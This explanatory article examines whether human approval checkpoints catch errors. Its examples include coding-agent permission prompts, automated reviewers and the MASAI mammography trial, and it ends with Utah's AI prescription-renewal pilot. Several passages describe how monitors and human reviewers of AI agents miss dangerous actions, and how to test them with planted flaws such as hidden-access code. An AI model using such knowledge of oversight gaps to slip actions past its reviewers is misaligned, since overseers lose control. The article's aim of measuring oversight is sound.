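# Which recurring human checkpoints in automated workflows catch errors

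## What is a recurring human checkpoint, and why does its approval rate say so little?

A human checkpoint is a point where an automated workflow waits for a person to approve, reject or renew something. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer, have made one form very common. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most commands that could change something. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes once, say yes and stop further prompts for commands of that form, switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or say no. After a yes, the agent works until its next request, which may come seconds later.

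Approval requests accumulate in a long session. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a software release during which Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time to run a log-reading command that the developer had already approved several times in that session. One of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

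Each of these permission prompts is a checkpoint because the action cannot go ahead until the person answers. A developer who watches an agent and interrupts it when something looks wrong is also supervising, but this is not a checkpoint because the work continues if the developer does nothing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of defences for AI agents, calls the permission-prompt mechanism "runtime approval" and counts it as the only kind of defence that pauses the agent for a human decision. A checkpoint is recurring when the same people meet it repeatedly, for new items or for the same item after a set time. Most recurring checkpoints are much older than AI agents: doctors renew prescriptions, committees approve changes to live computer systems, and nurses check each other's drug doses.

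Not every user still sees the stream of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on most Anthropic subscription plans have started in auto mode by default since 14 August 2026. In that mode, an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person, does most of the approving. The value of human approval has become a pressing question because agents now produce far more actions than people can read. In the sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 202 developers thought line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

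### Gates, renewals and signatures

Checkpoints differ in what the reviewer has to judge. At a gate, each new item waits until someone approves it. The item might be an agent's proposed command or an engineer's proposed change to a payroll system. The reviewer has to predict whether the item would do harm if it went ahead.

In a renewal, an existing approval lapses after a set time and someone must give it again because circumstances may have changed. The patient's kidneys may work less well than they did a year ago, or the employee with access to the customer database may have moved to another department. A renewal should catch approvals that were right when given but no longer are. Claude Code has a small renewal next to its gate, because permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends and the next session needs a new one. A "don't ask again" for a shell command carries over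 to later sessions in the same project.

With a signature, a person attests that something happened. For example, a second nurse signs that the dose matched the prescription, or an engineer signs that the team tested its backups. The error is a signed statement that is false. One act can serve as two kinds of checkpoint. Approval of a software change is a gate on the day it is given, and an auditor may treat the record of it as a signature a year later.

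The kinds of checkpoint also differ in what they record. A gate records each refusal. At a renewal, a bad approval can lapse because nobody applies to renew it, and these cases never enter the count. A nurse who finds a wrong dose will usually correct it and then sign, so a signature step can catch many errors and still have an approval rate close to 100%.

### Four quantities and an example

Whether an item is harmful depends on its effects, and the reviewer may see little of them. For example, the command `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the similar example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. The quantities below therefore depend on what an item would do, regardless of what the reviewer thought.

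Suppose 10,000 items reach a gate, 100 of them are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 300. The approval rate is 97%, the same rate Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. The table compares a careful reviewer, who rejects all 100 harmful items and 200 sound ones, with one who rejects 300 items at random without looking at any of them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
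|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of items reaching the checkpoint that are in fact harmful or wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Approval rate | Share of items the reviewer lets through | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | Share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer stops | 100% | about 3% |
| False alarms | Sound items that the reviewer stops | 200 | about 297 |

The random reviewer rejects, on average, 3% of the harmful items and 3% of the sound ones, and so stops about three harmful items. About one time in twenty, such a reviewer would stop none. A reviewer could even reject 300 items that are all sound, which would give a catch rate of zero with the same approval rate of 97%.

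A short formula shows where the information goes missing. Write b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f.

If 1% of items are harmful, replacing a reviewer who catches none of them with one who catches all of them lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, while a small change in the false alarm rate can move it by several. So where harmful items are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often the reviewer flags sound items.

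Anthropic's automated reviewer shows the effect with real data. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the filter flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut the share of benign actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52 real cases. Almost all of the rise in the approval rate came from fewer false alarms, and the approval rate alone would not show that the catch rate had fallen from about 93% to 83%.

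The approval rate is somewhat useful when harmful items are common, because it limits how high the catch rate can be. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 300 caught at most 30% of them. But usually nobody knows the base rate, which is needed to calculate that limit.

The approval rate also depends on how a workflow divides its work into items. Some agents ask for approval of each action. Others, such as the coding agent Devin, present a whole plan first and the finished code later. If ten out of 100 ten-action plans each contain one harmful action, a perfect reviewer of single actions approves 99% of the actions, and a perfect reviewer of whole plans approves 90% of the plans, though both stop all the harm. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but so few permission prompts. They may also read plans more closely, or reject harmless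 plans that aren't what they wanted.

People still quote approval rates because the software that asks for approvals also counts them. Measuring a catch rate takes extra work, because someone has to go back through the approved items and find out which ones were harmful. Few people keep the records needed to do this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 41 of the 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

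### Checkpoints that never reject anything

A reviewer who has approved every item for a year may be useless, because some reviewers approve without looking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of 107 practitioners said they approved permission requests by default, and 47.7% said they read them carefully. Both groups would approve a safe command, so a log of approvals doesn't show which reviewers read the command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy grants it.

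But an excellent reviewer who met only sound items would have the same record. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 90% chance that a set of 1,000 contains no harmful items, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject. Harmful items are plausibly rare at many checkpoints. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model rated nearly a million agent actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. This figure measures how many actions would be hard to undo, not how many were harmful, but it does suggest that most requests are routine.

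Automated reviewers can also approve nearly everything. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that its coding agent Codex took inside the company. The agent took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little damage. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Programs don't get bored, so a 99% approval rate is not by itself evidence that a reviewer is bored. It isn't evidence of accuracy either, because the snapshot doesn't show whether those seven were the right ones to deny.

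People who expect a review may also submit fewer bad items. The checkpoint itself then keeps the base rate of bad items low, and that rate could rise if the checkpoint were removed.

Changes in an approval rate are as hard to interpret as its level. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while the median size of the code changes stayed flat. The paper attributes the rise to a habit of approving. This explanation has some support, since the reviewers also put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But the size of a code change is a poor measure of whether the code is sound. If a team had learned to give its agents better instructions, the code would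 improve, and reviewers would also approve more of it and have less to comment on. The number that matters for safety is how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, and that remains unknown.

Frequent agreement between a human and an automated reviewer does little to settle such doubts, because high approval rates make agreement almost automatic. Two reviewers who each reject 3% of items at random, without reading anything, will agree on about 94% of them (0.97 × 0.97 for two approvals, plus 0.03 × 0.03 for two rejections).

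Agreement can also come from a shared blind spot. A person and a model that both see only the text python3 setup.py lack the same information and may both approve it for the same bad reason. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic showed each tester one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts and gave the same commands to its automated reviewer. The published counts imply that the tester and the reviewer agreed in 247 cases, both blocking the command in 137 and both letting it through in 110. So 45% of the agreements were errors, which were detectable only because the experimenters had planted the commands and knew that all of them were dangerous.

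## How can one measure whether a checkpoint prevents harm?

A high catch rate does not by itself make a checkpoint worth having. Someone who catches every mistake in the office lunch order prevents very little harm, while a pharmacist who catches one in ten overdoses may save lives. To put such cases on one scale, one can write the expected value of a single review as

value = p × d × r × L − c − f × k.

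The table explains the letters, with invented numbers for an engineer who approves the commands that an AI agent wants to run on a company's customer database. (The letter c, which stood for the catch rate in the formula for approval rates, is now a cost.)

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate of harmful items | 0.1% |
| d | Catch rate of the reviewer | 50% |
| r | Share of the caught harm that nothing later would have stopped | 80% |
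| L | Loss if a harmful item goes through | $20,000 |
| c | Cost of one review, including the delay | $2 |
| f | Chance that a review ends in a false alarm | 2% |
| k | Cost of a false alarm | $20 |

In this example, a review prevents an average of $8 in losses (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $20,000) and costs $2.40 ($2 plus 0.02 × $20), so the company gains $5.60 per review. If the engineer caught only 10% of harmful commands, a review would prevent $1.60 in losses and the company would lose 80 cents per review. The break-even catch rate is 15%. A company can usually work out what a review costs and roughly what an accident would cost, but it is much less likely to know the catch rate, which here determines whether the checkpoint is worth keeping.

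Some published rules for sending work to human review assume that reviewers catch every error. In the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to answers from AI systems, an answer is worth reviewing when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. At a fault probability of 30%, a review that costs 20% of the loss is worth it. But a reviewer who finds only half the faults prevents 15% of the loss on average, so the same review costs more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for the errors that remain after review, and the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the reviewer's false alarms.

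The values chosen for those terms matter a great deal. *READY or Not* (2026) compares 496 policies for deciding which of an AI agent's cases should go to a person, and assumes a success rate for that person. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person.

The formula also treats each item separately, although errors can build on one another. In a model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because the agent keeps working from its uncaught mistakes. This growth can make it best to review only a fraction of the actions, whereas if the harm per action were constant, the best policy would be to review everything or nothing. In an example where the harm per action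 is a third of the cost of a review, the best fraction is about a fifth. These numbers are illustrative, and this model, too, assumes that a review removes all the harm.

### Why the catch rate has to be the added catch rate

Most checkpoints have other safeguards around them. Suppose an automated filter stops 830 of 1,000 harmful commands, and a person reviewing all 1,000 without the filter would stop 600, a catch rate of 60%. With the filter in place, only the remaining 170 commands matter, and the 60% rate barely helps predict how many of those the person would stop. The person might stop only 17 if both catch the same blatant cases, such as a command to erase a whole disk, or all 170 if they catch different kinds of commands.

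The formula should use the added catch rate, which is the share of harmful items the reviewer stops out of those that every other safeguard missed. In the case with 17 catches, this rate is 10%, and a company that used the 60% instead would overstate the benefit of the review sixfold. Similarly, the base rate p should count only the harmful commands that get past the filter.

One can account for safeguards that act after the reviewer, such as a backup from which the company can restore a deleted table, in two ways. One can measure p and d only for items that every other safeguard would miss, and set r to 1. Or one can measure p and d at the checkpoint and use r to correct for the harm that later safeguards would undo. Doing both would subtract the same harm twice.

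### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops. The tester collects real errors, makes harmless copies and mixes them at random into the reviewer's ordinary items. The software must block any planted error the reviewer approves. For a coding agent, the planted error could be a command that deletes a customer table, shown in a normal permission prompt but disconnected from the database.

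Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for decades. The X-ray system occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictitious. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the version that US airports were then introducing stored each screener's responses, which were transferred to a Zip disk every three months.

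Such a test is useful only if the people who find fictitious bombs also find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines this at a European airport, where 728 screeners were shown 1.2 million projected images over four years. It compares their scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high for a screener who scored one standard deviation above the average as for an average screener.

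The scores themselves were less trustworthy than the ranking. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones, so a score of 90% on projected images does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats. One likely reason is that some projected images look fake. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

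Estimating a catch rate d to within ±e with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / e² seeds. If the catch rate is near 15%, the break-even point in the database example, that means about 200 seeds for a margin of five percentage points and about 1,200 for a margin of two. The European airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, so 200 seeds would take about 6,900 bags. A developer who answers 50 permission prompts a day, 1% of them seeded, would need 400 working days to see 200 seeds. A team of 40 such developers would need ten days, but the result would be the team's average catch rate.

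Seeding errors can make a checkpoint look more effective than it normally is, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Airports count this extra attention as a benefit, because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. But if a company seeds errors for one month and then stops, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors afterward. AI reviewers can react in a similar way. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial drafts, some of which contained one seeded wrong figure, and it checked more when the experimenter told it that errors were more common. It caught a third of the errors with one look at the source data and all of them with nine, so a catch rate measured without time pressure may not apply when reviewers have less time to check.

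A test that consists only of seeded errors also doesn't measure how often sound items are let through, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. The tester therefore has to count false alarms too. Buser and colleagues could not do this because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which held too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger had failed to take out. Seeded errors can also represent only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

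Seeded errors can measure the added catch rate if the tester first runs them past the other safeguards and shows the reviewer only those that get through. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a broader version for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Testers would place flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access, across all agent activity and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the people who back them up. Besides the airports, the proposal has a precedent in US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

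Researchers have used planted errors in a trial with nurses and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, as of November 2026 no frontier AI company had published such a test of the employees who review what its monitors flag. They expect that such a test would overstate real detection, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors even when they are being especially careful, they probably miss at least as large a share of real errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement, because a falling catch rate can reveal a loss of vigilance that a single test would miss.

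### Two independent reviews

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Software researchers have applied this capture-recapture method to inspections since 1992. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe the simplest form, in which two people review the same material without seeing each other's results.

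Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B is equally good at finding the errors A missed, B's 15 are half of all the errors, so there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so both missed about five. These figures also give estimated catch rates of 67% for A and 50% for B, without the need to plant errors.

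The weak point is the assumption that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. Some errors are easier to see, and both reviewers will tend to find those. Suppose the material contains 60 errors, 30 of which neither reviewer could find. The two lists could be unchanged, and the method would still estimate five missed errors when the true number was 35. The estimate is also too low if B has seen A's list, because the overlap grows.

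*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. El Emam and Laitenberger rated the method more favourably for two inspectors, using simulated code inspections and Chapman's small-sample correction (which gives 29.5 errors instead of 30 in the example above). But they judged it mainly by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting a document, which an estimate can do even when it is too low. By that measure, it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

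Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that the estimate of missed items is a lower bound if the reviewers' finds are not negatively correlated. Negative correlation can arise when the reviewers are specialists. If one looks for security holes and the other for accounting mistakes, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will include a large number of missed errors that may not exist.

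In their worked example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The AI reviewers could have missed anywhere from 0 to 800 acceptable papers, so the experts' acceptance rate only shows that they found between 13% and 100% of them. The overlap between the acceptable papers each AI reviewer found implies that they missed at least 150, so they found at most 44%. Estimating the number missed without assumptions about the reviewers requires the experts to read a random sample of the 800 rejected papers. Reading 192 of them gives the number to within 50, with 95% confidence.

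The equivalent for a checkpoint is to draw approved items at random and examine them closely enough to know which were harmful. This works well when errors are common. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* cites a Swedish hospital study that planned to read the records of 2,000 admissions, enough to estimate a rate of preventable harm near 5% to within one percentage point. At the database checkpoint, where one command in 1,000 is harmful, 2,000 approved commands would contain one or two harmful ones, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Double reviews have the same problem, but seeding avoids it because the tester chooses how many errors to insert.

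### Skipping the checkpoint at random

Seeds and double reviews measure how many errors a reviewer catches. To measure how much harm the checkpoint prevents, one can randomly assign items to go through it or skip it, then count the harm in both groups. The difference is p × d × r, with no need to estimate the three factors separately. The comparison excludes harm that another safeguard would have stopped, because the other safeguards protect both groups.

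A trial is difficult because it needs so many items. Suppose 2.0% of items cause harm without the checkpoint and 1.6% with it. The trial needs about 17,300 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If harm is ten times rarer, at 0.20% and 0.16%, it needs about 176,000 in each group. If one item in 10,000 causes harm without the checkpoint, and the checkpoint reduces harm by the same proportion, it needs about 3.5 million. Few hospitals or software teams handle that many items. A company whose agents take millions of actions a week could run such a trial in days, but only if it had a reliable way to recognise harm afterwards.

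Letting random items skip the checkpoint can't measure how much harm people prevent by taking more care when they expect a review. The people preparing items don't know in advance which ones will skip the checkpoint, so they take the same care with all of them. To include this deterrent effect, the experimenter has to assign whole teams to work with or without the checkpoint for a long period. This requires even more items than random skipping, because items from the same team resemble each other.

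### A trial that replaced part of a human check

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers removed part of a human check for some women and counted the harm that followed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either that standard or a procedure with fewer human readings.

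*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the new procedure in detail. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of mammograms were meant to receive a 10. Two radiologists still read these, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, the AI system's marks on suspicious areas.

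The main measure of harm was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table takes its final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), its reading counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), and its raw interval cancer counts from ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

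| | AI triage | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

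Radiologists did 44% fewer readings under the new procedure, and the interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate under double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the procedure narrowly met their criterion. The news release that ecancer carried announced a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

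The AI system chose which mammograms would keep a second reader, and it also helped the one radiologist who read the rest. The trial compared two whole procedures, so it cannot separate these effects. It therefore does not show that second readings are useless, or that a screening centre could safely drop them without adding the AI system. The radiologists also knew which procedure they were using, because each rolled a die before a session to decide, and most had long experience.

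MASAI also shows why later harm is worth counting as well as catches. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The additional cancers all count as successes in the sensitivity figure, although some would probably have been found at a later screening and a few might never have made the woman ill.

The trial data allow a rough estimate of an added catch rate. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader adds 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. In the double-reading group of MASAI, that would be about 23 of the 262 cancers found at screening. The first reader alone would then have found 239 of the group's 355 cancers, a catch rate of 67%. The second reader would have found 23 of the remaining 116, an added catch rate of 20%. The estimate mixes data from different countries, and some of the 116 cancers were invisible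 at the time of screening. Still, it suggests that a second expert's added catch rate can be much lower than the catch rate the same expert would have working alone.

### The ethics of seeding and skipping

Seeding deceives people at work and takes up some of their time. At the European airport, the screeners knew that the system was testing them, which removes most of the deception, and they learned at once whether a threat was fictitious. Using the results can be harder to defend. EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners with low scores, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. For such decisions, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching that level took 214 images per screener in an average half-year. In the last half-year, after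 most scores had risen close to the maximum, it took 324, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many, so penalties based on their scores would partly reflect chance.

The tester also has to make sure that no seeded error can do damage. A false drug order must never reach a patient, and a reviewer who reports a planted security hole should not trigger a real emergency response.

Skipping a check puts other people at risk, often without their knowledge. In the MASAI trial, the invitation letters included information about the trial, and women could opt out at the screening visit. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined and set a minimum of three detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That minimum was low, since double reading found 5.1 per 1,000. The AI group reached 6.1, and the trial continued.

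The tolerated increase of 20% was an ethical choice as well as a statistical one. In the double-reading group, it would have meant about 19 more interval cancers in exchange for about 48,000 fewer readings. An office that wants to skip approvals at random must also weigh its reviewers' time against other people's losses. Skipping is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the check helps and someone can undo the harm. When commands might permanently destroy data, the experimenter can run the unreviewed ones on a copy of the database.

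### Rule changes and thresholds

If a company can't allow checks to be skipped at random, one can compare the harm per item in the months before and after it introduces or drops a checkpoint. This comparison takes little effort and can capture the checkpoint's deterrent effect. But it can't separate the checkpoint's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

A common mistake is to credit a checkpoint added after a bad period with an improvement that was likely anyway. Suppose a software team usually has six outages a quarter, has 12 in one quarter, and responds by requiring approval for every change. If the next quarter has six, the checkpoint will seem to have halved outages, although the team should have expected six without it. A checkpoint can also change what people report. If an approval form asks about past problems, recorded harm may rise while actual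 harm falls.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Airport screeners' average score on projected images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better skill and how much from familiarity with images the screeners had seen before. If the airport had introduced a new training course halfway through, someone comparing scores before and after would have credited the course with the whole rise. A second airport with similar images but no new course could serve as a comparison group. If its scores rose by a similar amount, the course probably did little.

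Many checkpoints apply only above a threshold, so one can compare cases just above it with cases just below. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments of $10,000 or more. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should carry about the same risk of fraud, so a clear drop in losses just above the threshold would suggest that the approval works. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if people who know the threshold use it to avoid the check, for example if a fraudster asks for $9,900. An unusually large number of payments just below $10,000 can be a sign of this. Even a sound comparison covers only payments close to the threshold, and the manager may be better or worse at judging a payment of a million dollars.

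### Going back over past incidents

Investigators can use past incidents to determine whether a checkpoint could have prevented harm. For each incident, they establish whether the harmful item went through the checkpoint, what the reviewer could see at the time, and whether that was enough to justify rejecting it. If a reviewer had approved the harmful item in only three of 20 incidents, a perfect reviewer would have prevented at most those three. If the approval screen showed nothing unusual in those three cases, improving the screen would help more than reminding reviewers to pay attention.

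Mammography researchers have long done such reviews. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. A more attentive reader would have helped less with the others. Hindsight probably inflates the figure somewhat, since a faint shadow is easier to call suspicious once the investigator knows a tumour grew there. Mixing in old mammograms of women who stayed healthy, without telling the investigator which are which, reduces this bias.

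In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to review 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that reviewers with access to the full record could, in principle, often have found the error. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response to a flag removed the error.

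The choice of runs largely explains that last result. If a flag leads an agent to fix its mistake and the run then succeeds, the run does not appear in a collection of failures. Any study that starts from incidents likewise includes the checkpoint's misses but not its catches. Calculating a catch rate requires also counting the harmful items that the reviewer stopped. The MASAI researchers did this by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Most offices could attempt the same if they recorded why reviewers rejected items and somebody checked which rejected items would have done harm.

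### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a team wants to drop a checkpoint because it has had no incidents, the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases it has seen. If a share p of items is harmful, the chance that n items in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By the resulting rule of three, if nobody finds a harmful case among n, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is about 3/n. After 250 clean cases, as many as 1.2% of items could still be harmful. In the database example, a review is worthwhile when more than 0.03% of commands are harmful, so the company would need about 10,000 clean commands before its record could justify dropping the review. The same rule applies to seeded errors, so a reviewer who catches all of 250 seeded errors may still miss as many as 1.2% of errors of that kind.

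*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the evidence on side effects of treatments, gives the rule but warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for those effects. Similarly, a command counts as a clean case only if someone has checked what it did, so 10,000 approvals without a complaint do not qualify. The bound also assumes that future items will resemble past ones, so a company has to start counting again if it switches to a new agent or gives the old one access to another database.

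## Do prescription and treatment renewals catch errors?

A clinician who renews a prescription for a long-term drug mainly has to catch what has changed since the patient started it. The patient's kidneys may have weakened, letting the diabetes drug metformin build up in the blood. Someone on the blood thinner apixaban may have started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. A woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure may have become pregnant, and the drug can injure a fetus. Or a hospital doctor may have stopped a drug while the old prescription stayed active at the pharmacy.

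The prescription itself shows none of this, so the clinician needs other information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), a state agency that lets companies test AI products under temporary legal waivers, compared full health records with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network, in a May memorandum. A full health record contains laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A Surescripts record lists what pharmacies have dispensed, so it can reveal a new prescription drug that interacts with the old one, but not failing kidneys, a pregnancy or ibuprofen from the supermarket. A drug that a specialist stopped last month may also still look current.

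Many renewals go ahead without the full record or a close reading of it. According to the Office, requests in ordinary primary care often go into a queue, where a clinician covering for the patient's own doctor approves them with little review of recent tests or changes in health. Telehealth companies usually renew drugs without the patient's earlier records. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, without the prescriber's authorisation.

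The Office acknowledges that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. Its only cited source for the queue pattern is a pharmacy magazine article about health records that don't connect. Older British data are consistent with that pattern. *Who controls repeats?* (Zermansky, 1996) examined repeat prescriptions (the British term for renewals that need no new appointment) in 50 general practices. It found no sign that a doctor had reviewed the treatment in the previous 15 months for 72% of the prescriptions.

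### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions. The state signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, it screens for interactions using First Data Bank, a drug database. If everything fits the guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start new drugs or change a treatment plan.

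Such an interview can catch a new interacting drug if the patient mentions it or Surescripts lists it. For most other changes, the system depends on the patient to report them. The interview's eight topics don't include pregnancy by name, although a question about new medical events may bring it up. In Utah's similar pilot with the company Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, pregnancy is one of the answers that send the patient straight to a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

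*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes a pilot whose drug list had 192 entries at the time. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamins, melatonin and hay fever tablets. Others include antidepressants, birth control pills, steroids, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

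The Office also argues in its memorandum that access to full health records would add little safety, because the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and several statins, and the Office itself cites kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a full record can contribute. It also proposes that Doctronic require recent blood tests before renewing certain blood thinners and a diuretic on the list. So full records would probably matter for more of these drugs than the Office suggests.

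News reports disagree about how much physician review the pilot requires. Medical Economics (2026) described the first phase as covering 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
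| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports a 10% sample for phase two. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since October 2025.

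Only phase one has a human checkpoint for renewals the AI approves. In phases two and three, the prescription goes out before any physician review, so the review can at best correct a mistake later. The phase-three sample would also be slow to reveal a problem. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a 5–10% sample would include an average of only 0.5 to 1 of the wrong ones.

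### What the first five months measured

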